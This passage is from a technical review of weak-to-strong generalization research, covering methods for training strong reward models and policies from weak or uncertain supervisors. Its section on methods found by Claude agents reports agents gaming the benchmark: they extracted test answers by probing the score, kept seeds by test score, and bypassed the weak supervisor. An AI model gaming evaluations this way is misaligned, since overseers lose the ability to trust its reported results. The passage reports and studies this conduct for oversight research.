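The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once it reaches 0.5, the combined target always favors the student's own rounded answer. The supervisor therefore has most of its influence early, while $\alpha$ is small. If the student has learned an error by then, the new term reinforces it too. The cut-off for rounding moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as yes, which suits balanced datasets with only a few possible answers but not open-ended writing.

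On the language questions, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than plain training. It also helped little, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues got the best results from the extra training on the text of the answers.

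### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Random mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 similar comparisons and gets a random 30% of them wrong. A student that can't tell the wrong labels from the right ones gives the better answer in each pair about a 70% chance of being better. It then picks the better answer every time, although only 70% of its labels were correct.

This fails if the student can predict which labels will be wrong. If the supervisor mislabels the 300 pairs in which the better answer is shorter, a student with a feature for length can learn that exception along with the supervisor's rule, and then get the same 300 pairs wrong.

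Burns and colleagues tested both cases on a set of science questions, training simple classifiers on a language model's features. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its errors and gained almost nothing. When the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

Real supervisors fall between these extremes, and what a student learns depends on which patterns its features make easy to learn. A large pretrained model may have a feature that closely tracks whether a scientific claim is true, but no simple feature that tracks where a particular small model makes mistakes. In that case, the truth is easier to learn than the small model's mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although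 they had more capacity to learn them.

Training on weak labels also seems to make the right feature easier to use. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the pretrained model's features got 72% of the questions right. After fine-tuning the model on weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on its new features and reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

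Burns and colleagues' worry that pretraining had made the tasks unusually easy does not apply to their image test, because the student's features came from DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet labelled 56.6% of test images correctly, and the student trained on its labels reached 64.2%. The same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was about 42%.

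Their worry that future models will copy human errors more easily is harder to dismiss. When they made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy by adding its opinion to every question, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

### Measuring the gain by the disagreement

Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur turned part of this explanation into a bound in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Let $w$ be the supervisor's score for an answer, $s$ the student's and $r^*$ the true reward, and measure the distance between two scores by their mean squared difference. Then

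$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-r^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(w-r^*)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big].$$

The last term, called the misfit, is how far the student's predictions are from its supervisor's labels after training. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof assumes that the student can represent any function in a convex set, such as all weighted sums of a fixed list of features, and that training finds the member $s$ closest to the supervisor $w$. Then $\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(g-s)]\le0$ for any other member $g$, since otherwise moving slightly from $s$ toward $g$ would bring the student closer to $w$. If the true reward $r^*$ is in the set, the inequality holds for $g=r^*$, and the bound follows from writing $w-r^*$ as $(w-s)-(r^*-s)$, squaring it and taking the expectation.

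The student can improve on the supervisor when it cannot reproduce the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor's score is the true reward plus an error. If the error is unrelated to everything the student's features can express, the student's closest fit to that score is the true reward, and the misfit equals the whole error. If the error is instead half a point per paragraph and the student has a feature for length, the student can match the supervisor exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the bound does not guarantee any gain.

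Developers can measure the misfit without knowing any true rewards, but it equals a gain only under the bound's assumptions. The student's features must stay fixed, and some combination of them must give the true reward. The data must be sufficient to find the best fit, and the loss must be squared error, whereas developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. If a student scored every answer zero, its scores could differ greatly from its supervisor's and still be useless. The bound's assumptions exclude this case only because such a student cannot represent the true reward.

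### When training changes the features

Full fine-tuning changes a model's features, and pretraining may have supplied only a rough version of the one it needs. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how a reward model could find the exact feature during training. They represent a question and answer as a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, whose true reward is a sum over several criteria:

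$$r^*(x)=\sum_k r_k^*(\theta_k^\top x).$$

Each criterion, such as safety or clarity, depends on a single direction $\theta_k$. For each criterion, pretraining gives the student a smaller space of $s$ dimensions that contains the direction, but does not identify the direction itself. The supervisor is a small network that has learned one criterion well. The student generates examples that mostly vary within the space for that criterion, the supervisor scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

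Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the student's units for this criterion then line up closely with the right direction. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of $d$. The student's units for other criteria keep their directions if the student has enough of them and they overlap little with the space being trained.

The student surpasses its supervisor here mainly in breadth, because it learns the supervisor's criterion while keeping others that the supervisor lacks. The proof doesn't guarantee that the student will apply that criterion more precisely than the supervisor's errors allow, so it doesn't explain how a student could judge more comparisons correctly than its supervisor on the same task.

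The paper also proves that ordinary fine-tuning with correct rewards can erase related criteria. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and two related criteria, the units for the second criterion kept their direction almost perfectly under weak-to-strong training, but drifted under ordinary fine-tuning until they were closely aligned with the first criterion. The two procedures also used different examples and transformed the scores differently, so the simulation does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. The theory covers only the first layer of a two-layer network, and Awano and Suzuki tested it only on synthetic data.

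Training on the text of answers helped Burns and colleagues' reward models. Awano and Suzuki's theory offers one possible explanation, which is that this step may have focused the student on the relevant kind of answer. They add that the same step could push the units for other criteria toward the new criterion, making them easier to lose.

### Preferences from another dataset

Most weak-to-strong experiments test the student on data like its training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* also tested reward models on other people's preferences. It used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about avoiding harm (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The researchers trained on one dataset at a time, then tested on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind.

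The supervisor and student each used half of the training data, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion in one set of runs, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B in another. The table shows Llama's accuracy on the helpfulness datasets with plain weak-to-strong training, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the accuracy of a student trained on the original labels from the same training dataset.

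| Trained on | Tested on | Supervisor | Student, weak labels | Student, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 64.3% | 68.9% | 67.8% |
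| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 65.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 64.5% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1% | 62.7% | 64.7% |

A student that did well on familiar data could do little better than guessing on other datasets. One student trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 75.7% accuracy on familiar data to 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing gives 50%. A student's lead over its supervisor could also disappear. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on familiar data but had no lead on RAIL. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 3.1 points worse than its supervisor on familiar data and about equal to it on the other two datasets.

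However, the student outscored its supervisor by more than a point in five of the six unfamiliar tests in the table, sometimes by a larger margin than on familiar data.

Weak labels also caused only a small part of the loss of accuracy. Averaged over all the unfamiliar tests, students with plain weak-to-strong training scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the original labels of the dataset being tested. Students trained on the original labels of a different dataset scored 5.2 points below that model, so replacing those labels with weak ones accounted for only the other 1.2 points.

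The datasets differ in many ways. Questions average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred answers average 389 and 56. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and people supplied them in the other two. Some of the "errors" on an unfamiliar dataset may therefore be differences in what the labellers wanted, which a better training method could not remove.

The confidence loss produced large gains on yes-or-no language questions, but not with these reward models. Over all the tests, it did slightly worse than plain training on familiar data and almost the same on unfamiliar data. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, it lowered accuracy on familiar data by 3.8 points compared with plain training but raised it by 6.6 points on Anthropic Helpful.

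*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes keeping the student's features close to those it had before training. Its method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and minimises

$$L_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{Mean}\big[(h-h_0)^2\big],$$

where $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the ordinary loss on the weak labels, and $h$ and $h_0$ are the final-layer features of the student and the frozen copy for the same answer. Training takes about 14% longer, but using the finished reward model costs nothing extra.

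For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6% on familiar data, from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback. Stopping training early, or keeping the weights rather than the features close to their starting values, gave part of the gain. Across all the unfamiliar tests, ANCHOR cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but there remained a loss of 5.2 points that training on the original labels did not recover either. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

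These results seem to conflict with Awano and Suzuki's theory, in which weak-to-strong training preserves other features and training on correct labels can erase them. In this experiment, students trained on correct labels transferred better on average. But the theory requires students to generate their own examples, which these students did not do, so the experiment doesn't test it directly.

Nobody trained a policy against these reward models. In the closest test, the reward models picked the best of four answers to questions from UltraFeedback, and those trained with ANCHOR chose the right one 2.2 percentage points more often than those with plain training. Choosing among only four answers puts little optimization pressure on a reward model.

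### Methods found by Claude agents

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported much higher recovery on a preference task. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Both models were trained on comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included comparisons from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and their work cost about $18,000.

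Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, whose PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.93. The methods mostly use what the strong model already knows to judge the weak labels.

The method that scored 0.93 first finds a direction in the student's features that separates better answers from worse ones. It does this without labels, using the fact that the judgment should reverse when the two answers swap places. It then uses the weak labels to determine which end of the direction means "better". Training then gives more weight to comparisons where the direction and the weak label agree, and very little to those where they disagree.

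After that, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves toward those that make its judgments more confident and consistent. If $p$ is the student's probability that the first answer is better, and $p'$ the same probability with the answers in the opposite order, each comparison earns

$$\big(1-|p-(1-p')|\big)\cdot|2p-1|.$$

A student that gives the better answer 90% in both positions has $p=0.9$ and $p'=0.1$, and earns 0.8. One that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first earns only 0.16. This reward removes errors caused by position bias, but a student that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent and can still be wrong. The method therefore depends on the earlier steps having found the right direction.

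Another method, which scored 0.78, treats the weak label as noisy evidence. It prompts the untrained strong model to judge which answer is better, using several prompts and showing the answers in both orders, then estimates how often the supervisor errs on similar comparisons. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such comparisons, Bayes' rule gives A a 73% chance. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, A's chance falls to 31%. The student trains on these probabilities, which the method then updates twice using the student's predictions. The agents' method is similar to the corrections for known error rates, except that the rates differ between comparisons and are estimated without correct labels.

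A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the comparisons whose weak labels best fit the strong model's features. A label scores well if a simple classifier can predict it from those features and if similar comparisons have the same label. This should remove scattered mistakes, but it could keep systematic ones. For example, if the supervisor always labels the longer answer as better, its wrong labels are easy to predict and similar comparisons have the same wrong labels. Of the last two methods, one starts with the labels the supervisor is most confident about, and the other softens the labels that are hardest for the strong model to learn.

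### Gaming the score and transferring the methods

The agents could submit predictions for the test comparisons as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one. Some also extracted the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up, starting with the five comparisons they were least sure about.

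On other tasks, agents bypassed the weak supervisor. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. Others ran tests on programs instead of predicting whether the programs were correct. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

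Even with those entries removed, 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new preferences. The agents chose what to try next using scores from the same test, including the part from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so those datasets no longer measured performance on unseen data. The researchers searched far less to reach their baseline of 0.23.

Testing the methods on other tasks was therefore a better check. The researchers took two methods that agents had developed on chat preferences and tested them on judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the best result from the earlier methods. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made programming results worse. It relied on judgments the strong model made before training, which were much less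 accurate for programs.

The gains did not extend to a production model. The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with preferences about helpfulness, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore little evidence about the methods that scored above 0.9. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's own preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They had prompted it only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have elicited more of its knowledge.

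## Using uncertainty to learn from weak supervisors

Weak labels would be more useful if developers knew which ones to doubt. The student could then learn mainly from the reliable labels, and developers could train a policy more cautiously where neither the supervisor nor the student is reliable.

### From weak confidence to cautious training

This proposal has three steps. First, a weak supervisor labels comparisons between answers and estimates the probability that each label is right. These probabilities must be higher for right labels than for wrong ones, even on questions too hard for the supervisor.

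Second, a strong reward model learns from the labels, with more weight on those with higher confidence. It also estimates its uncertainty about each score it gives. Its scores must be more accurate than the supervisor's labels, and its uncertainty must be high where its scores are still wrong.

Third, developers train a policy on those scores and lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. This must raise the true reward, even when the policy starts producing answers unlike any the supervisor labelled.

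A weak supervisor's confident mistake can pass through all three steps uncorrected. The reward model gives the wrong label extra weight and learns it with little uncertainty, so the policy gets a high reward that the third step does not lower.

Anthropic's list of open problems comes closest to stating this proposal. Among the remedies for a flawed reward, it suggests training only on episodes where developers are very confident that the reward is correct, then measuring the model's true reward. This involves confidence and a policy, but not a strong reward model with its own uncertainty. Researchers have tested parts of the full chain, but apparently no one has published a test of all of it.

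### Filtering and weighting

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 comparisons. It is confident about 600 of its labels, and 90% of those are right. It is doubtful about the other 400, and 55% of those are right. In total, 540 + 220 = 760 labels are right, or 76%.

The student could treat all the labels equally or learn only from the confident ones. It could also weight each label by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the label is right. A confident label with $p = 0.9$ then has a weight of 2.20 and a doubtful one with $p = 0.55$ has a weight of 0.20, so it takes 11 doubtful labels to match one confident label. If the labels' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives these weights.

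The last column of the table assumes that the student pools five labels on very similar comparisons, three of them confident and two doubtful.

| Method | Labels used | Share of total weight on right labels | Chance that the pooled labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equally | 1,000 | 76% | 93.1% |
| Confident labels only | 600 | 90% | 97.2% |
| Log-odds weights | 1,000 | 88% | 97.2% |

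Filtering and weighting do equally well here because two doubtful labels can never outweigh the majority of three confident ones. Weighting has an advantage when all the labels on some subject are doubtful. If none of the 600 confident labels concerns topology, filtering leaves the student with no labels on that subject. Weighting keeps the doubtful ones, and the majority of 100 doubtful labels on one kind of topology proof would still be right about 84% of the time.

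Filtering can therefore leave the student with accurate labels on unrepresentative questions. Anthropic lists a similar trade-off, between accurate labels on unrepresentative tasks and inaccurate labels on representative ones, as an open question.

### When confident mistakes share a feature

Now suppose that in 40 of the 60 confident mistakes, the supervisor prefers a flawed proof because it cites a famous theorem that does not apply. These 40 make up 17% of all mistakes. With log-odds weights, they account for 52% of the weight on wrong labels, and with filtering, they are 67% of the mistakes that remain.

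Suppose also that 60 of the doubtful labels are correct rejections of proofs with the same flaw. If the student treats all the labels equally, there are 60 against the citation and 40 in favour, so it learns that the citation is a bad sign. Log-odds weighting changes the total weights to 12 against and 88 in favour, so the student learns that the citation is a good sign. Filtering removes all 60 correct labels.

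An overall calibration test would not reveal the problem, because 90% of the confident labels are still right.

The later steps would not correct it either, because every reward model trained on the weighted labels would probably learn to reward the citation. The policy could then add the citation to any proof, and a mistake in 4% of the labels could spread to most of its answers.

### Confidence on hard questions

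*Trust Functions* tests whether a weak model's internal activations show which of its labels are right. Using questions with known answers, the researchers trained a small network on the activations at the last token of each answer. They then used this network to score the weak model's labels on other questions, and trained the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

The table shows how well the scores worked. The ranking column gives the chance that a right label scores higher than a wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5.

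| Task | Ranking | Calibration error (ECE) | Kept labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.92 | 0.03 | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 0.91 | 0.02 | 95% |
| MATH problems | 0.84 | 0.14 | 95% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad-level) problems | 0.83 | 0.11 | 69% |

On the olympiad-level problems, almost a third of the most trusted labels were wrong. This suggests that trust scores are less reliable when the supervisor can't answer most of the questions, but difficulty may not be the only reason, because the weak models also differed between tasks.

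The MATH result shows that filtering can work with poor calibration, because filtering uses only the order of the scores. Log-odds weighting also needs accurate probabilities. If the supervisor gives a label a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 75%, the label gets a weight of 2.9 instead of 1.1.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing the same number of general-knowledge labels. The supervisors were the smallest OLMo2 and Qwen3 models, which answered only 43.1% and 52.6% of the test questions correctly.

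| Training labels | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest probability according to the supervisor | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels chosen by an existing reward model | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
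| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For OLMo2, most of the gain came from selecting which weak labels to use. The supervisor's probabilities hardly helped, so the activations must have contained information that those probabilities lacked. For Qwen3, randomly chosen weak labels gave 87% of the gain from correct labels, so better selection could add little.

The trust function has to be trained on questions with known answers, in the same format as the questions it will be used on. It worked when the researchers trained it on one multiple-choice test and applied it to others, but it was less reliable when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess puzzles. Developers who want to supervise new mathematical research would have to train it on easier problems, where the signs of a correct label may be different.

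Like some model judges, the trust function could also become less accurate during reinforcement learning, as the policy's mistakes get harder to spot.

### Combining several weak supervisors

If supervisors make different mistakes, their disagreement can show which labels to doubt. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used five small models from different families to supervise Qwen-7B in judging whether proposed answers to science exam questions were correct. The supervisors were right 69% to 73% of the time, and Qwen-7B reached 89.8% accuracy when trained on correct labels.

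The student model outputs an amount of evidence for each verdict, $\alpha_{\text{yes}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{no}}$. The probability of "yes" is $\alpha_{\text{yes}}/(\alpha_{\text{yes}}+\alpha_{\text{no}})$, and more total evidence makes this estimate more certain. For example, evidence of 8 and 2 gives 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, while evidence of 80 and 20 gives the same 80% with a standard deviation of only 4 points.

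For a label $k$, the main part of the loss is

$$\log(\alpha_{\text{yes}}+\alpha_{\text{no}})-\log\alpha_k.$$

The first term depends only on the ratio of the evidence for "yes" to the evidence for "no", so it cannot determine the total. A second term determines the total by reducing the evidence for the verdict that each label rejects. If all five supervisors choose "yes", this term reduces only the evidence for "no", but if they split, it reduces both and the student stays uncertain. Each supervisor's own probabilities also affect how much its label counts.

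The table shows the performance gap recovered (PGR), averaged over three runs. The confidence loss is the extra term from Burns and colleagues that strengthens the student's own answers.

| Supervision | Without the confidence loss | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 0.603 | 0.714 |
| Five supervisors, losses averaged | 0.641 | 0.754 |
| Five supervisors, weighted by estimated accuracy | 0.643 | 0.768 |
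| Five supervisors, Bayesian method | 0.627 | 0.828 |

With five supervisors, the Bayesian method was better than simple averaging only when the researchers also used the confidence loss. It then reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for averaging, a difference of 13 questions in a test of 1,000. These accuracy results do not show whether the student was more uncertain when it was wrong, which the second step of the proposal requires.

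Cui and colleagues also found that any two supervisors gave the same verdict on about 75% of questions, and took this as a sign that the supervisors' mistakes complement each other. But two models that are each right 71% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on only 59% of questions. At 75% agreement, both are wrong on about 16% of questions, twice as many as with independent mistakes. Some of this overlap probably comes from questions that are hard for every small model. On those questions, treating five matching labels as five independent pieces of evidence makes the student too confident.

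*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the student learn how much weight to give each supervisor. Training starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, and then the student adjusts the weights. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it had no information about the supervisors' accuracy. This could fail if most of the supervisors make the same mistakes, because the student would learn those mistakes from the first examples.

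### Agreement on similar steps

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, used agreement to choose labels for a process reward model in biology, on questions about how reducing one gene's activity affects another gene. Checking every reasoning step would take experts too long, so the researchers collected six automatic labels per step. Three came from a language model that judged the step under three different prompts. The other three came from smaller models that tried to complete the reasoning from that point, and depended on how often each model reached the correct answer.

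They used two measures of reliability. Self-consensus is one minus the variance of the six labels, so it is 1 when all six match and 0.75 when they split evenly. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in the data. They divided the steps into four groups by whether each measure was high or low, then chose solutions so that the four groups were about equally common in the training set.

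They tested the reward model by having it choose the best of eight solutions about a type of cell absent from its training data. Its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) was about 64.5% when trained on 100,000 selected solutions and 64.0% when trained on all 351,000. In a separate test, training only on steps where both measures were high used 62% of the labels and gave almost the same result as using all of them.

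Steps on which the supervisors disagreed were also useful when the supervisors agreed about similar steps. These steps gave poor results on their own, but adding them to the most reliable group improved performance on the new cell type. A filter that kept only unanimous labels would have discarded them.

Selection did not always help. When the reward model chose between solutions from another policy, it scored 70.6% after training on the full set and 68.4% or 69.7% after training on selected sets. On a different biological task, training on the selected sets improved the score by about a point. The clearest benefit of selection is therefore similar performance with less data.

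Neighbourhood consensus measures whether the supervisors agreed about each similar step, not whether those steps were correct. If every supervisor makes the same mistake about a biological mechanism, both measures will be high. The supervisors also had advantages that a weak supervisor would lack. The judge had 32 billion parameters, eight times as many as the reward model, and had access to the correct final answer. The experiment therefore tests learning from unreliable labels rather than from a less capable supervisor.

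### Choosing a supervisor for its student

The most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that fit a weighted sum of fixed features using squared error. They split a supervisor's error $e$ into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student's features can reproduce and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that they cannot. The mean squared errors are then

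$$\text{supervisor}=\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student}=A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would still make with perfect labels.

Suppose $A=0$. Supervisor X has an error of 0.30, of which the student can reproduce 0.25. Supervisor Y has an error of 0.50, of which the student can reproduce only 0.05. The student's error is 0.25 if it learns from X and 0.05 if it learns from Y, even though X is more accurate.

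Weighting the supervisors by their accuracy can also increase the student's error. If the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate combination of X and Y gives X a weight of 0.625 and Y a weight of 0.375. A student trained on that combination has an error of about 0.10, twice that of a student trained on Y alone. The best weights for the student are 0.17 for X and 0.83 for Y, which reduce its error to 0.04.

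Unlabelled questions are not enough to find these weights. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which both supervisors give exactly the same labels, but the true answers differ. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. A developer without any correct labels cannot tell which world they are in.

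A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose the weights. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many differences between the possible students remain unresolved. With five supervisors, there are at most four such differences, however many features the student has. The proofs do not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the student's features, or the Bradley–Terry loss. But they suggest using a small set of correct labels to compare the students that each supervisor produces, instead of comparing the supervisors.

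### Shared errors and disagreement

A strong student might recognise a weak supervisor's confident mistake because it already knows the answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses checking whether the student knows the answer before trying to improve the weak labels. Developers would need to do this check before training the student on those labels, because afterwards it may have copied the mistakes.

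In the earlier example, suppose the untrained student judges 80% of comparisons correctly and its mistakes are independent of the supervisor's. It disagrees with 156 of the 600 confident labels. The supervisor is wrong in 48 of these and the student in the other 108. A specialist who checks all 156 finds 48 of the supervisor's 60 mistakes, whereas checking 156 of the 600 labels at random would find about 16.

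If the student shares the supervisor's 40 mistakes about the famous theorem, it disagrees with only 124 labels, and only 16 of those are wrong. Checking 124 labels at random would find about 12 mistakes. The method misses the 40 shared mistakes, which are the ones a policy could most easily exploit.

Shared errors are therefore a central weakness of the proposal. Li and Cai cite a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, as evidence that weak-to-strong gains depend on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the supervisor and student complement each other. A person or a model from another family may be a more useful supervisor than a slightly more accurate model that makes the same mistakes as the student.

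Disagreement between a supervisor and a student cannot measure an error they share, because that error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the supervisor gives a proof 5 points and the student gives it 7, the true mark could be 5 or 7, but it could also be 2 if both overrate the proof. Li and Cai prove that the same holds for groups of supervisors, whose disagreements show how their errors differ but not the error they share.

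*Trust Functions* also reports mixed results for agreement between supervisors. Keeping only the labels on which two weak models agreed worked better than random selection for all three OLMo2 students, but worse for the three largest Qwen3 students.

In 2025, Anthropic suggested automatically detecting inputs where a strong model understands something a weak model does not, and said that, as far as it knew, this was unexplored. Such a detector would help separate the 48 cases where the student is right from the 108 where it is wrong, but it would still miss mistakes that both models make.

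### Passing on what training changed

Two methods from 2026 avoid weak labels altogether. They train a small model with reinforcement learning and pass on the change that this training caused. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare the small model's probabilities before and after training:

$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x).$$

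If the small model has reached the optimum of KL-penalised training, then by the formula behind DPO, $\Delta$ equals the small model's reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant for each question. The student can therefore use $\Delta$ as its reward, with its own KL penalty of strength $\alpha$.

Suppose the small model has two ways to continue a solution, and training raises the probability that it checks its work from 5% to 20%. This multiplies the odds of checking by 4.75. At $\alpha=1$, a larger student that already checks its work 30% of the time would then do so 67% of the time. If the student copied the small model, it would check its work only 20% of the time.

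The results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, show the same difference. Reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28.5% to 51.3%. A 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7%. Copying the small model lowered the student's score to about 50%, while learning from how reinforcement learning had changed the small model raised it to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

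Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the small model less influence. Their student trains on its own verifier rewards, which give a gradient $g$ at each token. The small model supplies only a direction $d$, of length 1, which shows how its training changed its preferences for the next token. The student uses

$$\tilde g=g+\lambda\,(d^\top g)\,d.$$

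If $g=(3,4)$, $d=(1,0)$ and $\lambda=1$, the new gradient is $(6,4)$. The part along $d$ doubles and the rest stays the same. The new gradient is zero only when the old one is, so the small model affects how fast the student learns but does not give it a new goal. Students with 8 billion parameters reached the level of their 4-billion-parameter teachers in 33% to 67% fewer updates than with GRPO.

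Both methods pass on errors in the rewards. If the small model learned to write "Certainly" because a faulty verifier rewarded the word, $\Delta$ would reward the student for writing it too. Park and colleagues' method would speed up learning from the student's own faulty verifier wherever the error points along $d$. They warn that strengthening only updates that agree with the small model can magnify a consistent bias, so they gradually strengthen opposing updates too.

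The change also comes with no measure of its reliability. A $\Delta$ near zero might mean that the reward did not favour either continuation, or that the small model rarely produced text like this during training. In the main experiments, the small models learned from automatic verifiers on problems with known answers. The methods can therefore reuse reliable feedback on a larger model with less compute, but they do not provide feedback on work that nobody can check.

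### From better labels to better policies

Most of the results above measure whether a student labels or ranks answers correctly. A policy can still exploit a reward model that is accurate on such tests, so experiments that train a policy are more informative.

*Trust Functions* includes an experiment on olympiad-level mathematics. The researchers used GRPO to train larger models on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a supervisor that solved only 4.3% of the AIME test problems.

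| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 18.9% |
| Weak answers, chosen at random | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| Weak answers chosen by the trust function | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| Correct answers | 22.9% | 27.4% |

Students trained on answers chosen by trust scored within a point of students trained on correct answers. But randomly chosen answers already gave 73% of the possible gain for the smaller student and 84% for the larger one. As in the experiments with random rewards, some of the improvement in Qwen models may have little to do with whether the answers are right.

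In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) weighted preference labels by the weak model's confidence. They fine-tuned weak models with at most 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of a set of human comparisons, had them label the rest, and trained larger policies on those labels with DPO. If the weak model gives its preferred answer a probability $p$ of being better, the comparison gets a weight of $2p-1$. A label at 90% gets a weight of 0.8 and one at 55% gets 0.1, a ratio of 8. The ratio would be 11 if the weights were log-odds.

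On Anthropic's HH dataset, the resulting policy did better than one trained with DPO on human labels alone, even when the weak model had learned from only 20% of the human comparisons. In an earlier test, training on the 30% of comparisons with the most confident weak labels beat training on all the weak labels. One explanation is that confident labels tend to be for clear-cut comparisons, while human labels include many mistakes and many choices between responses of similar quality.

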